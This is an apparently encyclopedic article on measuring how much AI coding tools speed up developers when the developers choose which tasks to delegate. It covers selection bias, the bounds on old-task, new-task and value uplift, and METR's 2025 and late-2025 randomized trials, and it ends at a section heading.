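# Measuring the effect of AI coding assistance when developers choose which tasks to delegate

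## What is being measured, and how choosing tasks changes the answer

AI coding tools use large language models to write, change and explain software. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 84% of professional developers had adopted such a tool or wanted to. *Uplift* is the change in a developer's productivity that these tools cause. It can be measured in time (the same work in fewer hours), output (more finished work in the same hours) or value (work that is worth more). Employers want to measure uplift because they pay for the tools. People who study the pace of AI progress want to measure it because much of AI research is programming.

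Comparing work done with AI to work done without it can misestimate uplift because developers choose which tasks, or parts of tasks, to hand to the tool. This choice is called *delegation*, and it is not random. In a study of people who work with coding agents, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 59% worked without the agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, 38% when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task, and 51% when they wanted to understand the problem deeply or practice a skill.

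Anthropic (2025) found similar habits when it surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, and interviewed 53 of them, about their use of its AI model, Claude. They tended to delegate work that was easy to check, self-contained, low-stakes or boring, and they kept high-level design for themselves. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) reviews earlier research in which developers were most likely to delegate the tasks they liked least, writing tests and documentation, and least likely to delegate the one they liked most, building new features.

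Developers differ in which tasks they delegate to AI. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes coding sessions in which one developer gladly had AI set up a new project but refused to let it debug, and another avoided the debugging task because its specification was incomplete. At Anthropic, however, debugging was the most common daily use of Claude. So there is no standard correction for *task selection*, which is any process that makes the observed, submitted or delegated tasks differ from a developer's work as a whole. The size and even the direction of the correction depend on who is choosing and which tool they are using.

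### Tools, records and study designs

A *coding assistant* suggests code while a person writes. A *coding agent* carries out a multi-step task by itself, reading and editing files, running tests and returning a result. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, typically took about 20 actions between human inputs in August 2025, up from about 10 six months earlier. Agents complicate even the timing of a task. Some developers told METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, that they struggled to report their hours because they worked on something unrelated while the agent ran.

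Much of the evidence comes from *telemetry*, the automatic records of tool use and work events that software companies already keep. These events include *commits*, which are saved sets of changes to the code, and *pull requests*, which are sets of changes that a developer submits for review before they become part of the project. Telemetry covers thousands of people at little cost, but it doesn't show how long an AI-written change would have taken by hand.

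A *randomized trial* assigns AI at random to developers or to tasks, so that the groups with and without AI do not otherwise differ on average. The random assignment may determine whether a developer is free to use AI or whether the developer must use it, and these are different experiments.

Without randomization, researchers often use *difference-in-differences*. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic version, which needs two groups and two periods. Suppose developers who adopt an agent go from 10 merged pull requests a month to 14, while colleagues who have not adopted it go from 8 to 9. The adopters gained 4 and the others gained 1, so the estimated effect is 3 pull requests a month. Because the method compares changes, the adopters' higher starting point does not by itself bias the estimate. The estimate is right if, without the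 agent, both groups would have changed by the same amount on average, which economists call the parallel-trends assumption. That assumption fails if, for example, people adopt an agent just as a heavy coding phase begins.

Even when the assumption holds, the design estimates the effect only for adopters, and only on the outcome the researchers count. If adopters start making small fixes they used to skip, the three extra pull requests are a real increase, but they aren't comparable to the ones adopters made before.

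### The two times of a task

Every task has two possible durations, Y(1) with AI and Y(0) without it, which statisticians call *potential outcomes*. The effect of AI on the task is Y(1) − Y(0), which is negative when AI saves time. Nobody observes this effect for a single task, because the developer does the task only once, with or without AI. Repeating the task would not help much, since the developer would already know the solution.

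Now take a developer who has delegated some tasks and done the rest by hand. The records show Y(1) for the delegated tasks and Y(0) for the others, so a simple comparison gives

observed gap = mean Y(1) of delegated tasks − mean Y(0) of other tasks.

Subtract the mean Y(0) of the delegated tasks from this expression and add it back. Nothing has changed in total, but the terms can now be regrouped:

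observed gap = (mean Y(1) of delegated tasks − mean Y(0) of delegated tasks) + (mean Y(0) of delegated tasks − mean Y(0) of other tasks).

The first bracket is the *effect of use*, the difference AI makes on the tasks for which the developer uses it. The second is the difference in how long the two groups of tasks would have taken by hand, which economists call selection bias. The equation is an identity, so it holds in datasets of any size. More data makes the estimate of the sum more precise but does not separate the two parts.

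The economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke derive the same identity in *The Experimental Ideal* with an example from health. In a large American survey from 2005, people rated their health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). Those who had spent a night in hospital in the past year averaged 2.79, compared with 2.07 for those who had not. This gap is more likely to exist because sick people go to hospital than because hospitals make people sicker, and this selection may be large enough to hide a real benefit of hospital care.

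With coding tools, the bias makes the comparison understate the time AI saves when developers delegate long, tedious tasks, which have a high Y(0), and overstate it when they delegate small chores. Suppose the chores take 30 minutes by hand and 27 with AI, while the other tasks take 60 by hand. The delegated chores then take 55% less time than the other tasks, but AI has shortened them by only 10%.

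### Ten tasks and five time savings

Valid estimates of AI's effect can differ widely, as this hypothetical example shows. A developer has ten tasks. Six of them each take 60 minutes without AI and 75 minutes with it, because the developer has to correct the output. The other four each take 120 minutes without AI and 40 with it. The developer knows this and delegates only those four.

The ten tasks take 6 × 60 + 4 × 120 = 840 minutes by hand. They take 6 × 60 + 4 × 40 = 520 minutes if the developer can choose when to use AI, and would take 6 × 75 + 4 × 40 = 610 minutes if the developer had to use it for every task.

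| Comparison | Minutes | Time saving |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice against no AI | 520 against 840 | 38% |
| AI used on everything against no AI | 610 against 840 | 27% |
| Average delegated task against average other task | 40 against 60 | 33% |
| Delegated tasks only, with AI against without | 160 against 480 | 67% |
| Free choice against no AI, after the developer withholds three suitable tasks | 400 against 480 | 17% |

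None of these is an arithmetical mistake, and a different kind of study would produce each one.

The 38% is the *effect of availability*, the difference between having AI to use at will and not having it. A trial measures this by randomly assigning whether AI is allowed and leaving the other choices to the developer. METR's first trial, reported in Becker, Rush and colleagues' *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), used this design and told developers to use AI as much or as little as they thought would make them most productive. The effect of availability is usually the relevant number for an employer deciding whether to buy licenses.

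A company that orders its staff to use AI for everything would get the 27% saving. Under that order, this developer would spend an extra 15 minutes on each of the six unsuitable tasks, or 90 minutes in total. Laboratory experiments with a fixed exercise also measure the effect of using AI, but on a task the researcher chooses. An exercise like the four suitable tasks would show a 67% saving, and one like the other six would show a 25% slowdown.

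Comparing AI-assisted with unassisted work in telemetry gives the 33% figure. AI cuts 80 minutes from the average delegated task, but these tasks would have taken 60 minutes longer than the others by hand, so the comparison shows a gap of only 20 minutes (−20 = −80 + 60). The 33% is fairly close to the effect of availability only by coincidence.

The 67% is the effect of use on the delegated tasks. Enthusiastic accounts of AI tools tend to report this type of number, which can be true but describes the part of the job where the tool works best. The effect on the whole job is 67% multiplied by the share of working time that the delegated tasks would have taken by hand. Here that share is 480 of 840 minutes, or 57%, so the effect on the whole job is 38%. This calculation requires Y(0) for the delegated tasks, which the records lack. It also assumes that having AI available leaves the other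 tasks unchanged.

In the last row, the bias arises before tasks are randomly assigned. The developer doesn't want to do a two-hour task by hand when AI could finish it in 40 minutes, and so submits only one of the four suitable tasks. The seven tasks submitted are then randomized correctly, and 17% is the correct effect for those seven, but it is less than half the effect on the developer's actual work. In METR's later trial, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

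Missing a few tasks can substantially change the measured effect because time savings are so concentrated. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that, across occupations, the task with the largest saving accounted for about 70% of a user's total time reduction. A study that omits that task would miss most of the time saved.

The example assumes a developer who knows where AI helps. A developer who delegated the six unsuitable tasks and did the four suitable ones by hand would need 930 minutes and be 11% slower than with no AI. The effect of making AI available therefore depends on the developer's judgment as well as on the tool, and that judgment can be poor. Developers in METR's early-2025 trial took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had saved them 20% of their time.

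### When the list of tasks changes

So far the developer has done the same ten tasks with or without AI. But under free choice, the developer has 320 minutes left. Suppose they spend that time on eight more suitable tasks, at 40 minutes each. The 840-minute day is full again, now with six unsuitable tasks and twelve suitable ones. By hand, these tasks would have taken 6 × 60 + 12 × 120 = 1,800 minutes.

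The developer's productivity uplift is calculated from the ratio of time without AI to time with it. On the original ten tasks, this ratio is 840 / 520, an uplift of +62% (equivalent to a time saving of 38%). On the new list, it is 1,800 / 840, an uplift of +114%. The tool is the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from the change of list.

In a note of May 2026, METR gives names to these quantities. *Old tasks* are the ones a person would do in a typical day before AI is available, and *new tasks* are the ones the same person does once it is. New tasks need not involve AI. Uplift on old tasks is the factor by which the time without AI exceeds the time with AI for the old list, and uplift on new tasks is the same factor for the new list. *Value uplift* is the factor by which the worth of the person's whole output rises, allowing for the changed mix. METR argues that,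 under some simplifying assumptions,

uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ uplift on new tasks.

Uplift on old tasks understates the benefit of AI because it ignores *task substitution*, the chance to move time towards tasks that AI has made faster. Uplift on new tasks overstates the benefit, since it is based on how long the new list would have taken by hand, and nobody would have chosen that list without AI.

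Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, set out the mathematics. Let x₀ be the old list (so many of each kind of task) and x₁ the new one. Let c₀ be the time costs per task before AI and c₁ the costs after, none of them higher than before. Write c·x for the total time that list x takes at costs c, and u(x) for its value. Working time T is the same in both periods and the developer uses all of it, so c₀·x₀ = T and c₁·x₁ = T. Then:

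- uplift on old tasks: A = (c₀·x₀) / (c₁·x₀) = T / (c₁·x₀)
- value uplift: V = u(x₁) / u(x₀)
- uplift on new tasks: B = (c₀·x₁) / (c₁·x₁) = (c₀·x₁) / T

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the developer knows accurately how long each task takes and always picks the most valuable list that fits into T. The second is that value scales with quantity, so twice as much of everything is worth twice as much.

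*Why A ≤ V.* With AI, the old list takes only T / A, so the developer could do A times as much of everything on it in the working time T. By the scaling assumption, this would be worth A × u(x₀). The developer had that option and chose x₁, so x₁ must be worth at least as much: u(x₁) ≥ A × u(x₀). Dividing by u(x₀) gives V ≥ A.

V cannot exceed B. Without AI, the new list would take B × T, but dividing every item on it by B would make it fit in T. This smaller list is worth u(x₁) / B. The developer could have done it before AI arrived but chose x₀ instead, so u(x₀) ≥ u(x₁) / B. Rearranging gives V ≤ B.

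Economists have known a version of this result, with money in place of hours, for a century. When prices change, last year's shopping basket and this year's give different measures of inflation, and the true change in the cost of living lies between them. METR credits the inequalities to a 1924 paper by Konüs.

METR gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing documents and pull requests. Before AI, each one takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. The value of the day is √(documents × pull requests), which is highest when the engineer splits the day equally between the two, however long each one takes. The engineer therefore goes from 4 documents and 4 pull requests to 4 documents and 8 pull requests.

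The old list took 8 hours and would now take 4 + 2 = 6, an uplift of 8 / 6, or +33%. The new list takes 8 hours and would have taken 4 + 8 = 12 before, an uplift of 12 / 8, or +50%. Value rises from √16 = 4 to √32 ≈ 5.66, or +41%. The differences between the three measures are too small to change many decisions.

The measures diverge quickly when AI has a larger effect on one kind of work. In METR's other case, a pull request takes 5 hours before AI and 1 hour after, so an engineer who used to finish 0.8 of a pull request in half a day now finishes 4. The old task list took 8 hours and would now take 4.8, a gain of 67%. The new list takes 8 hours and would have taken 4 + 20 = 24 before AI, a gain of 200%. Value rises from √3.2 ≈ 1.79 to 4, a gain of 124%. One person could therefore report that this engineer's productivity tripled, and another that it rose by two thirds in the same week, depending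 on which task list they used.

How well one kind of work can replace another determines where value uplift falls between the bounds. In the earlier case, AI halves the time for a pull request. If each pull request is useless without its own document, the engineer can produce 5⅓ pairs a day instead of 4, and value rises by 33%, the lowest possible increase in the model. If pull requests and documents are interchangeable, the engineer can drop documents, write 16 pull requests and double the value of the day.

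An earlier draft of *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) tabulates how the gain in total output depends on whether the sped-up work can replace other work. For a fivefold speedup on tasks that took 10% of a person's time before AI, total output rises by 8.7% if the sped-up work cannot replace any other work, by 17.5% if the person keeps the same division of time, and by 400% if it can replace everything else. If the 10% is instead the share of time after AI arrived, the gain with no replacement is 40% rather than 8.7%. A study that reports a speedup and a share of time therefore needs to say when it measured the share.

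### Cadillac tasks

Cunningham illustrates the extreme case with a machine that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Judged by what people bought before, the invention is worth almost nothing, because they spent almost nothing on gold. Suppose they now make many things out of gold and spend 1% of their income on it. That gold would have cost their whole income at the old price, so judged by what they buy now, the invention has doubled their wealth. This result is absurd, because steel and bronze had served nearly as well.

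METR uses *Cadillac task* for work that people take up only because AI has made it quick to do. The analogy comes from Cunningham's draft, which compares AI to a change that makes a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota, rather than one that makes all cars cheaper. Many people would then drive a Cadillac, but their gain would be less than the full difference between the old prices, because they had chosen not to pay that difference before.

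Cunningham and Whitfill give an example from their own lives. One of them began building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working application in one go, which cut months of work to minutes. He had built almost no such apps before, which is evidence that they were worth little relative to the time they would have taken. Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that such tasks are common, and that this partly explains why workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while GDP growth remains modest. This is a conjecture, because their model shows that the gap can be arbitrarily large but not how large it is in any actual workplace.

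Suppose a developer with a 40-hour week spends 2 hours having an agent build a data dashboard that would have taken 80 hours by hand, and AI doesn't help with any other work. Uplift on old tasks is zero. The new list of tasks would have taken 38 + 80 = 118 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is +195%. If the dashboard is worth as much to the team as 3 hours of ordinary work, value uplift is 41 / 40, or +2.5%.

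Staff at Anthropic estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done without Claude. They mentioned dashboards and other nice-to-have tools, but also tests, documentation and exploratory work. Some of this may be valuable. A missing test can cause serious problems, and a team may have skipped it out of short-sightedness even though it was worth an hour's work. The label fits a task only if the person was right to think it wasn't worth doing by hand.

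The ordering as a whole depends on the same condition, and METR says that the ordering can reverse in practice. People divide their time according to the uplift they perceive, which may differ from the actual uplift. Suppose AI halves the time for documents and does nothing for pull requests, but the engineer believes the reverse and spends seven hours of the day on pull requests, finishing 7 pull requests and 2 documents. Uplift on old tasks is still 8 / 6, or +33%, because the old list would now take six hours. Uplift on new tasks is only 9 / 8, or +12.5%. Value falls from 4 to √14 ≈ 3.74, a loss of 6.5%. The new-task figure is now below the old-task figure, and the change in value is below both.

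An engineer may also give an agent work that they could do better without it, in order to learn how to use it, so the current mix of delegated tasks is a poor guide to how useful the agent is now. Tasks also have no natural unit, so any list of them depends on how someone has divided up the day's work.

In Cunningham and Whitfill's model, u is whatever the decision-maker is trying to maximize. Developers who keep a task because they enjoy it, or delegate one because it bores them, are partly maximizing something other than their employer's profit. The bounds then apply to value as the developer judges it, and the value to the company can lie outside them.

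### What counts as productivity

Most studies avoid the problem of measuring value by counting something else, and the choice of what to count can matter as much as the choice of tasks. METR's engineer who went from 4 pull requests a day to 8 would show a 100% gain in telemetry, twice the highest of the three uplift measures. In the case with the larger speedup, pull requests rise fivefold while value slightly more than doubles. The count is accurate in both cases, but it covers only the kind of work that AI sped up and leaves out the documents.

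Studies of AI coding assistants show little agreement on what to count. Wittig and colleagues reviewed 45 papers and industry reports and found 187 different *markers*, meaning measures or questions used to capture productivity or something related to it. A typical study used five. The markers range from lines of code and merged pull requests to test coverage, stress and satisfaction, but studies that set out to measure productivity mostly chose markers of time and output.

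Even in the most common category, time, the results are not all comparable. Some researchers measured how long a task took, in seconds, hours or percentage change. Others asked developers to rate their agreement that they felt faster. The time until a reviewer approves a pull request is close to the time until it is merged, but not the same. Wittig and colleagues concluded that they could compare the direction of the effect across studies, but usually not its size, so they did not attempt a pooled estimate.

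Results based on developers' perceptions were more favorable (71% positive, 7% negative) than those based on objective measures (55% positive, 14% negative). Part of the gap may come from survey wording, because a developer who disagrees with a statement such as "my productivity has improved" may mean that nothing changed or that things got worse. The comparison is exploratory, since one paper could contribute several results and the two groups of studies did not measure the same things.

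Standard productivity statistics miss some benefits of AI assistance. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* points out that workers may take the time they save as leisure on the job, or spend it on work they find more fulfilling, and be better off either way. Other effects take years to appear. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) lists six factors in developers' productivity with AI, including the rate of task completion and technical expertise. The second covers whether continued use of AI weakens developers' skills, which can happen even as they complete tasks faster.

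Wittig and colleagues also looked for confounders, circumstances that could explain part of a reported effect. They found 44 in the 27 studies that explicitly examined productivity, but the typical study discussed just one. Developers' experience came up most often, in six studies. The complexity of the task or project, which directly affects what people choose to delegate, came up in four. Of the 44 confounders, 21 appeared only in METR's early-2025 trial.

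## METR's early-2025 trial: developers choose the tasks, chance decides on AI

From February to June 2025, METR ran a randomized trial on the ordinary work of experienced programmers. Most earlier experiments had used artificial exercises. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* cites one in which AI made developers 56% faster at writing a very basic web server. That exercise required no knowledge of existing code and probably resembled much of what language models see in training. METR's participants worked on large projects they already knew well. They chose the tasks, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one.

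### How the trial worked

The 16 participants were regular contributors to open-source projects, including scikit-learn and Transformers, two machine-learning libraries, and the main compiler for the programming language Haskell. On average, participants had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues paid participants $150 an hour. They chose not to pay a bonus per finished task, since that might have tempted people to split tasks up or lower their standards.

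Each developer first listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix and features to add. METR asked for tasks of two hours or less, so developers broke up larger ones where they could. METR flipped the coin for each task only after the developer had forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI barred. A fair coin gives a split at least this uneven about one time in ten.

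On an AI-allowed task, the developer could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and coding agent, usually with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR supplied Cursor subscriptions and taught the basics in a 30-minute call. On AI-barred tasks, developers could not use any generative AI, including AI autocomplete, but could use search engines.

Developers did the tasks in whatever order they liked and submitted each result as a pull request, usually for another contributor to review. They reported their active working time before the review and any further time spent on changes the reviewer asked for. The task's duration is the sum of the two, so it excludes time spent waiting for a reviewer. Developers also recorded their screens. On the tasks with recordings, the recorded times gave a slowdown of 25% and the self-reported times gave 24%, which suggests that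 developers reported their time accurately.

Developers listed the tasks before the coin flip decided whether they could use AI, so splitting one job into several pull requests or padding it with extra code could not make them look more productive with AI. This can happen in studies that count output.

### From recorded times to a percentage

METR wanted to estimate the change in task time:

S = (mean time with AI allowed / mean time with AI barred) − 1.

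Becker and colleagues estimated it with a regression on the logarithm of each task's time:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

Here T is the time the task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The constants α and δ describe how actual times relate to forecasts, and ε is everything else that affected the time. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so β measures a proportional effect, which e^β − 1 expresses as a percentage.

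The regression gives the 19% slowdown, for which METR reports a confidence interval of +2% to +39%. These figures imply that β is about 0.174, with a standard error of about 0.08.

The coin flip alone makes the comparison fair on average. But tasks take anywhere from minutes to hours, and this variation can hide a difference of 19%. The forecast accounts for part of it. Forecast and actual times correlated at 0.64 for AI-allowed tasks and 0.59 for AI-barred ones. If the correlation between their logarithms is about 0.6, the forecast explains 36% of the variation (0.6²) and shrinks the standard error by a fifth, so METR would have needed about 50% more tasks to be equally precise without it. The forecast cannot bias the comparison, because developers made it before they knew the assignment.

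The regression also corrects for chance differences in difficulty between the two groups of tasks. Developers had forecast an average of 116 minutes without AI for the tasks that ended up AI-allowed and 106 minutes for the others, so the AI-allowed tasks were probably a little harder. A simple ratio of the average times shows a slowdown of 34%. Dividing 1.34 by 116/106 gives 1.22, or a 22% slowdown, so the difference in difficulty accounts for most of the gap between 34% and the regression's 19%.

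### What developers and experts expected

Before the coin flips, developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. After the trial, an exit survey asked them how much AI had changed their speed, with 2 meaning twice as fast. Their answers, weighted by how many tasks each person had done, came to a time saving of 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, developers expected to need 76 minutes with it and later believed they had needed 80, while the measured effect corresponds to 119 minutes.

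Becker and colleagues also described the trial to 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts, and offered to pay them more for closer predictions. The economists predicted a time saving of 39% and the machine-learning experts 38%.

The evidence for this gap between belief and outcome is stronger than the evidence for the slowdown. The lower end of the interval, +2%, is close to zero but 22 percentage points from what developers believed afterwards. METR (2025) considered making the gap its headline for this reason, and because it expected the gap to hold in more settings than the 19% slowdown. But it led with the slowdown because it was confident in the measurement and thought that "overestimate" alone would understate the result.

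Developers could still tell which tasks suited AI better, though they misjudged the point at which it would start to save time. AI did not slow them down on the third of tasks where they had forecast the largest savings (33% or more), and the slowdown grew steadily as the forecast saving shrank. A developer who holds back the tasks that look best for AI is therefore probably holding back tasks with better-than-average results.

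### Which effect the trial measures

The 19% figure measures the effect of having AI available, and it applies to tasks that developers submitted knowing they might have to do them without AI.

Becker and colleagues checked 44 recordings of AI-allowed tasks and found that developers prompted no AI model in about 16% of them, although they used AI autocomplete on most tasks. If AI made no difference to that 16%, the measured 19% slowdown implies a slowdown of roughly 23% (19 / 0.84) on the remaining tasks. The recordings also showed developers using AI on 3 of 54 AI-barred tasks. Both deviations make the two groups more alike, so they would normally shrink a measured effect rather than turn a speedup into a slowdown.

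It is harder to know what developers left off their lists. Participants called the submitted tasks "completely standard", though smaller than their usual work, and METR's own review agreed, but this evidence covers only the tasks they submitted. During recruitment, no one mentioned being reluctant to give up AI. After the trial, one developer said they would be unlikely to take part again because they did not want to do half their work without it. METR also excluded a developer for widespread cheating on the first batch of tasks, which may have removed someone who relied heavily on AI. If developers withheld tasks on which AI would have saved a lot of time, the true effect on their work was better than the measured 19% slowdown. The confidence interval does not account for this problem, which made the estimate in METR's follow-up trial unreliable.

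The lists also left out reviewing other people's code and discussing designs. Because developers committed to their lists in advance, the trial could not capture any benefit from task substitution. It measured uplift in time on a fixed list. Tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it, so the uplift was 1 / 1.19 − 1, or −16%.

### Why the tasks took longer

The slowdown is puzzling because developers could have avoided it by not using AI. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. They warn that this analysis is speculative because the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

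Overconfidence in AI explains the puzzle most directly, because developers who believe AI is saving them a fifth of their time have no reason to stop using it.

The developers knew the code well, so AI had less to contribute. The slowdown was larger on tasks where developers rated themselves as experienced, and on those they could do without looking anything up. AI could still help with unfamiliar tasks. One developer, who was using Git hooks for the first time, estimated that the task would have taken three more hours without AI.

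The size of the projects also seems to have made AI less helpful. Developers reported that AI edited unrelated parts of the code, and one said a large change "introduced as many errors as it fixed". The evidence for this effect is mostly developers' impressions and the contrast between these projects and the small exercises in earlier experiments.

The trial has better data on the AI's reliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. In the recordings of AI-allowed tasks, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded everything and wrote the solution by hand.

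Finally, experienced contributors know things about a project that nobody has written down. One described a line of code that had to stay because of an odd case involving older versions. The AI had no information about this case. The only evidence for this explanation is developers' comments.

The evidence for ten other explanations was mixed or missing. Several developers said the experiment had led them to overuse AI, but those who reported normal use were slowed down too. AI may have encouraged developers to do more than the task required. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), and those who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others. Developers may also have accepted working more slowly because AI made the work more comfortable. Some found working with AI less tiring, and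 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

The trial also found no clear evidence that AI led to worse first drafts. Developers spent an average of 15 minutes on changes after review when AI was allowed and 9 minutes when it was not, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. They might have got more out of the models by having them make many attempts and keeping the best one, but the trial did not test this.

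Becker and colleagues found evidence against the remaining six explanations, which include unfamiliar editing software, outdated models and flaws in the analysis. Developers mostly used models that were among the best available at the time. Other checks involved repeating the estimate with different data or assumptions:

| Version of the estimate | Change in task time |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | +19% |
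| Simple ratio of average times | +34% |
| Without 25 early tasks that METR randomized by another method | +20% |
| Only developers who used similar editors with and without AI | +24% |
| Only developers with no accidentally unfinished tasks | +21% |
| Only developers with no accidentally unfinished AI-barred tasks | +42% |
| Two extreme assumptions about changes after review, for tasks nobody had reviewed yet | +14% and +23% |

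Every version shows a slowdown, but the estimate can vary widely when it uses only part of the data. It rises from 21% to 42% between two similar groups of developers.

### Objections to the result

The computer scientist Ben Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, argues that the design cannot support a precise estimate, partly because developers chose the order of their tasks after learning the assignments. If they did the tasks without AI in the morning and left the AI-allowed ones for the evening, tiredness would lengthen the AI-allowed tasks even though the assignments were random. Becker and colleagues heard no reports of this, but they could not see developers' whole working days and do not rule it out.

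Tasks can also affect one another, for example if practice with Cursor on one task makes the next one faster. Becker and colleagues tested this by leaving out up to each developer's first eight AI-allowed tasks, and the slowdown stayed about the same. Most participants had already used language models for tens or hundreds of hours, and one of them, Burckhardt, recalls in *Using AI in the development of stdlib* that he had access to a private test of OpenAI's models in 2020. Only 44% of the participants had used Cursor before, but their slowdown was similar to that of the others.

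Recht also objects that the regression assumes AI has the same proportional effect on everyone. This objection is less damaging, because with random assignment β estimates the average difference in log time even if the effect varies between people. The assumption matters for the next step, which converts that difference into a ratio of average times. Recht would rather report only the averages and their spread, but the averages show a larger slowdown, 34%. METR has since published the data, as he asked.

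The small sample is a more serious weakness. METR's main interval treats the 246 tasks as independent, although only 16 people did them. When Becker and colleagues allowed for similarities between one developer's tasks, most methods gave similar intervals, but one that resampled the developers as well as their tasks gave a somewhat wider one. The main interval starts at +2%, so a slightly wider one could include zero. Three quarters of developers were slower with AI, but some of these individual estimates rest on very few tasks (one participant completed only two). The trial is therefore strong evidence that these developers did not save the time they thought they had, but weaker evidence that AI slowed them down. Recht doubts the error bars but agrees that people are far too optimistic about the gains.

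Many readers objected that hardly anyone knows their code as well as these developers did. METR agrees. Joel Becker told Patrick McKenzie, in *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, that the setting was "extremely weird" and that its unusual features probably drive the result. The trial is consistent with large savings on small new projects, or for people working in unfamiliar code, but it included no such projects and so cannot confirm those savings.

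The projects' high standards also limit how widely the result applies. Becker explained to McKenzie that developers' professional reputations depend on submitting excellent code, so they clean up or rewrite AI output that falls short. In preliminary tests on some of the same projects, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a task right but left out documentation or important tests. A team willing to accept such work might have saved time. But the standards also make the comparison fairer, because developers had to meet them with or without AI. Otherwise, AI could have appeared to save time by lowering quality.

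One participant, who posts online as Ruby, reports looking at social media while a prompt was running and staying there much longer than the prompt took, a delay that has little to do with the quality of the code. The recordings partly fit this account, since developers were idle for a somewhat larger share of the time on AI-allowed tasks. But Ruby was more conscientious during the trial than in everyday work, and METR had asked developers to report only active time. Distraction may therefore add more time to tasks in ordinary use than it did in the trial.

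The 19% slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025 and is not a reliable estimate for the coding agents of late 2026. Developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, and Becker told McKenzie that METR was not claiming the slowdown still held by July, when the paper appeared. By February 2026, METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, though its follow-up trial gave only weak evidence of how much.

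## METR's late-2025 trial: developers withhold tasks they want AI for

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many open-source developers were moving to agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The design was almost the same as in the first trial, but by February 2026 METR no longer trusted the method. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) gives the results and explains why METR thought the true effect of AI was probably larger.

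### What the trial found

The data cover 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks, over three times as many tasks as in the first trial. Ten of the developers had taken part before. The 47 new ones came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller, newer and less mature. METR paid everyone $50 an hour, down from $150.

The estimated effect of AI on task time was −18% for returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for new developers (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group, or slowed them down a little.

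The estimate for returning developers moved from a 19% slowdown in the first trial to an 18% time saving in the late-2025 trial. METR wrote the saving as "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, mistakenly describes the estimate as "essentially unchanged".

That swing is probably too large to be chance alone, since the two estimates differ by about 0.37 on the log scale, with a standard error of roughly 0.17 if the samples are independent. But it does not measure how much the tools improved, because only 10 of the original 16 developers returned, they worked on different tasks for a third of the pay, and they may have been more selective about which tasks they submitted.

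The size of the saving also depends on which average the analyst uses. METR's regression on log time gives equal weight to a 20% saving on a short task and a 20% saving on a long one. Suppose AI lengthens a 10-minute task to 12 minutes and shortens a 200-minute task to 160. Averaged on the log scale, the change is about −2%, although total time falls by 18%. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) reanalyzed the returning developers' data to estimate the change in average time and found −25%, compared with −18% from the log-time regression. He counted only nine returning developers in the data and drew no further conclusion from so few.

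### Missing people and missing tasks

A growing share of developers told METR that they would not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing. One participant in the first trial, when invited back for the second, wrote "I'm torn" because they wanted to help but liked AI too much to give it up. If the developers who decline are the ones AI helps most, the trial underestimates how much time AI saves developers in general, though its estimate can still be right for those who took part.

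The direction of this bias is likely but not certain, because declining shows only that a person likes AI or expects a lot from it. Participants in the first trial also expected a lot from AI, but it slowed them down.

METR thinks selection increased mainly because developers expected more from AI, and that the pay cut contributed. The fee partly compensates developers for working without AI, so lowering it deters more of those who would miss AI. It may also deter developers who can earn more elsewhere, and nobody knows whether AI helps them more or less than average. Since pay and tools changed together, their effects on who took part can't be separated using this data.

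Of the developers who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Submitting such a task meant a 50% chance of having to do it by hand, which would take 18 hours longer. If AI saves more time on the withheld tasks than on the submitted ones, the trial understates the saving.

This kind of withholding predates agents. Ruby, who took part in the first trial, did not want to risk having to work without AI on tasks that seemed too important or daunting. AI doesn't necessarily save the most time on such tasks.

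Some developers also said that agents had changed the types of task they attempted. Developers who expect to lose AI on half of their tasks have less reason to choose tasks with it in mind, so the tasks they submit match neither those they chose before AI nor those they would choose if it were always available. The trial therefore misses some of the benefit of task substitution.

### Unfinished tasks and uneven quality

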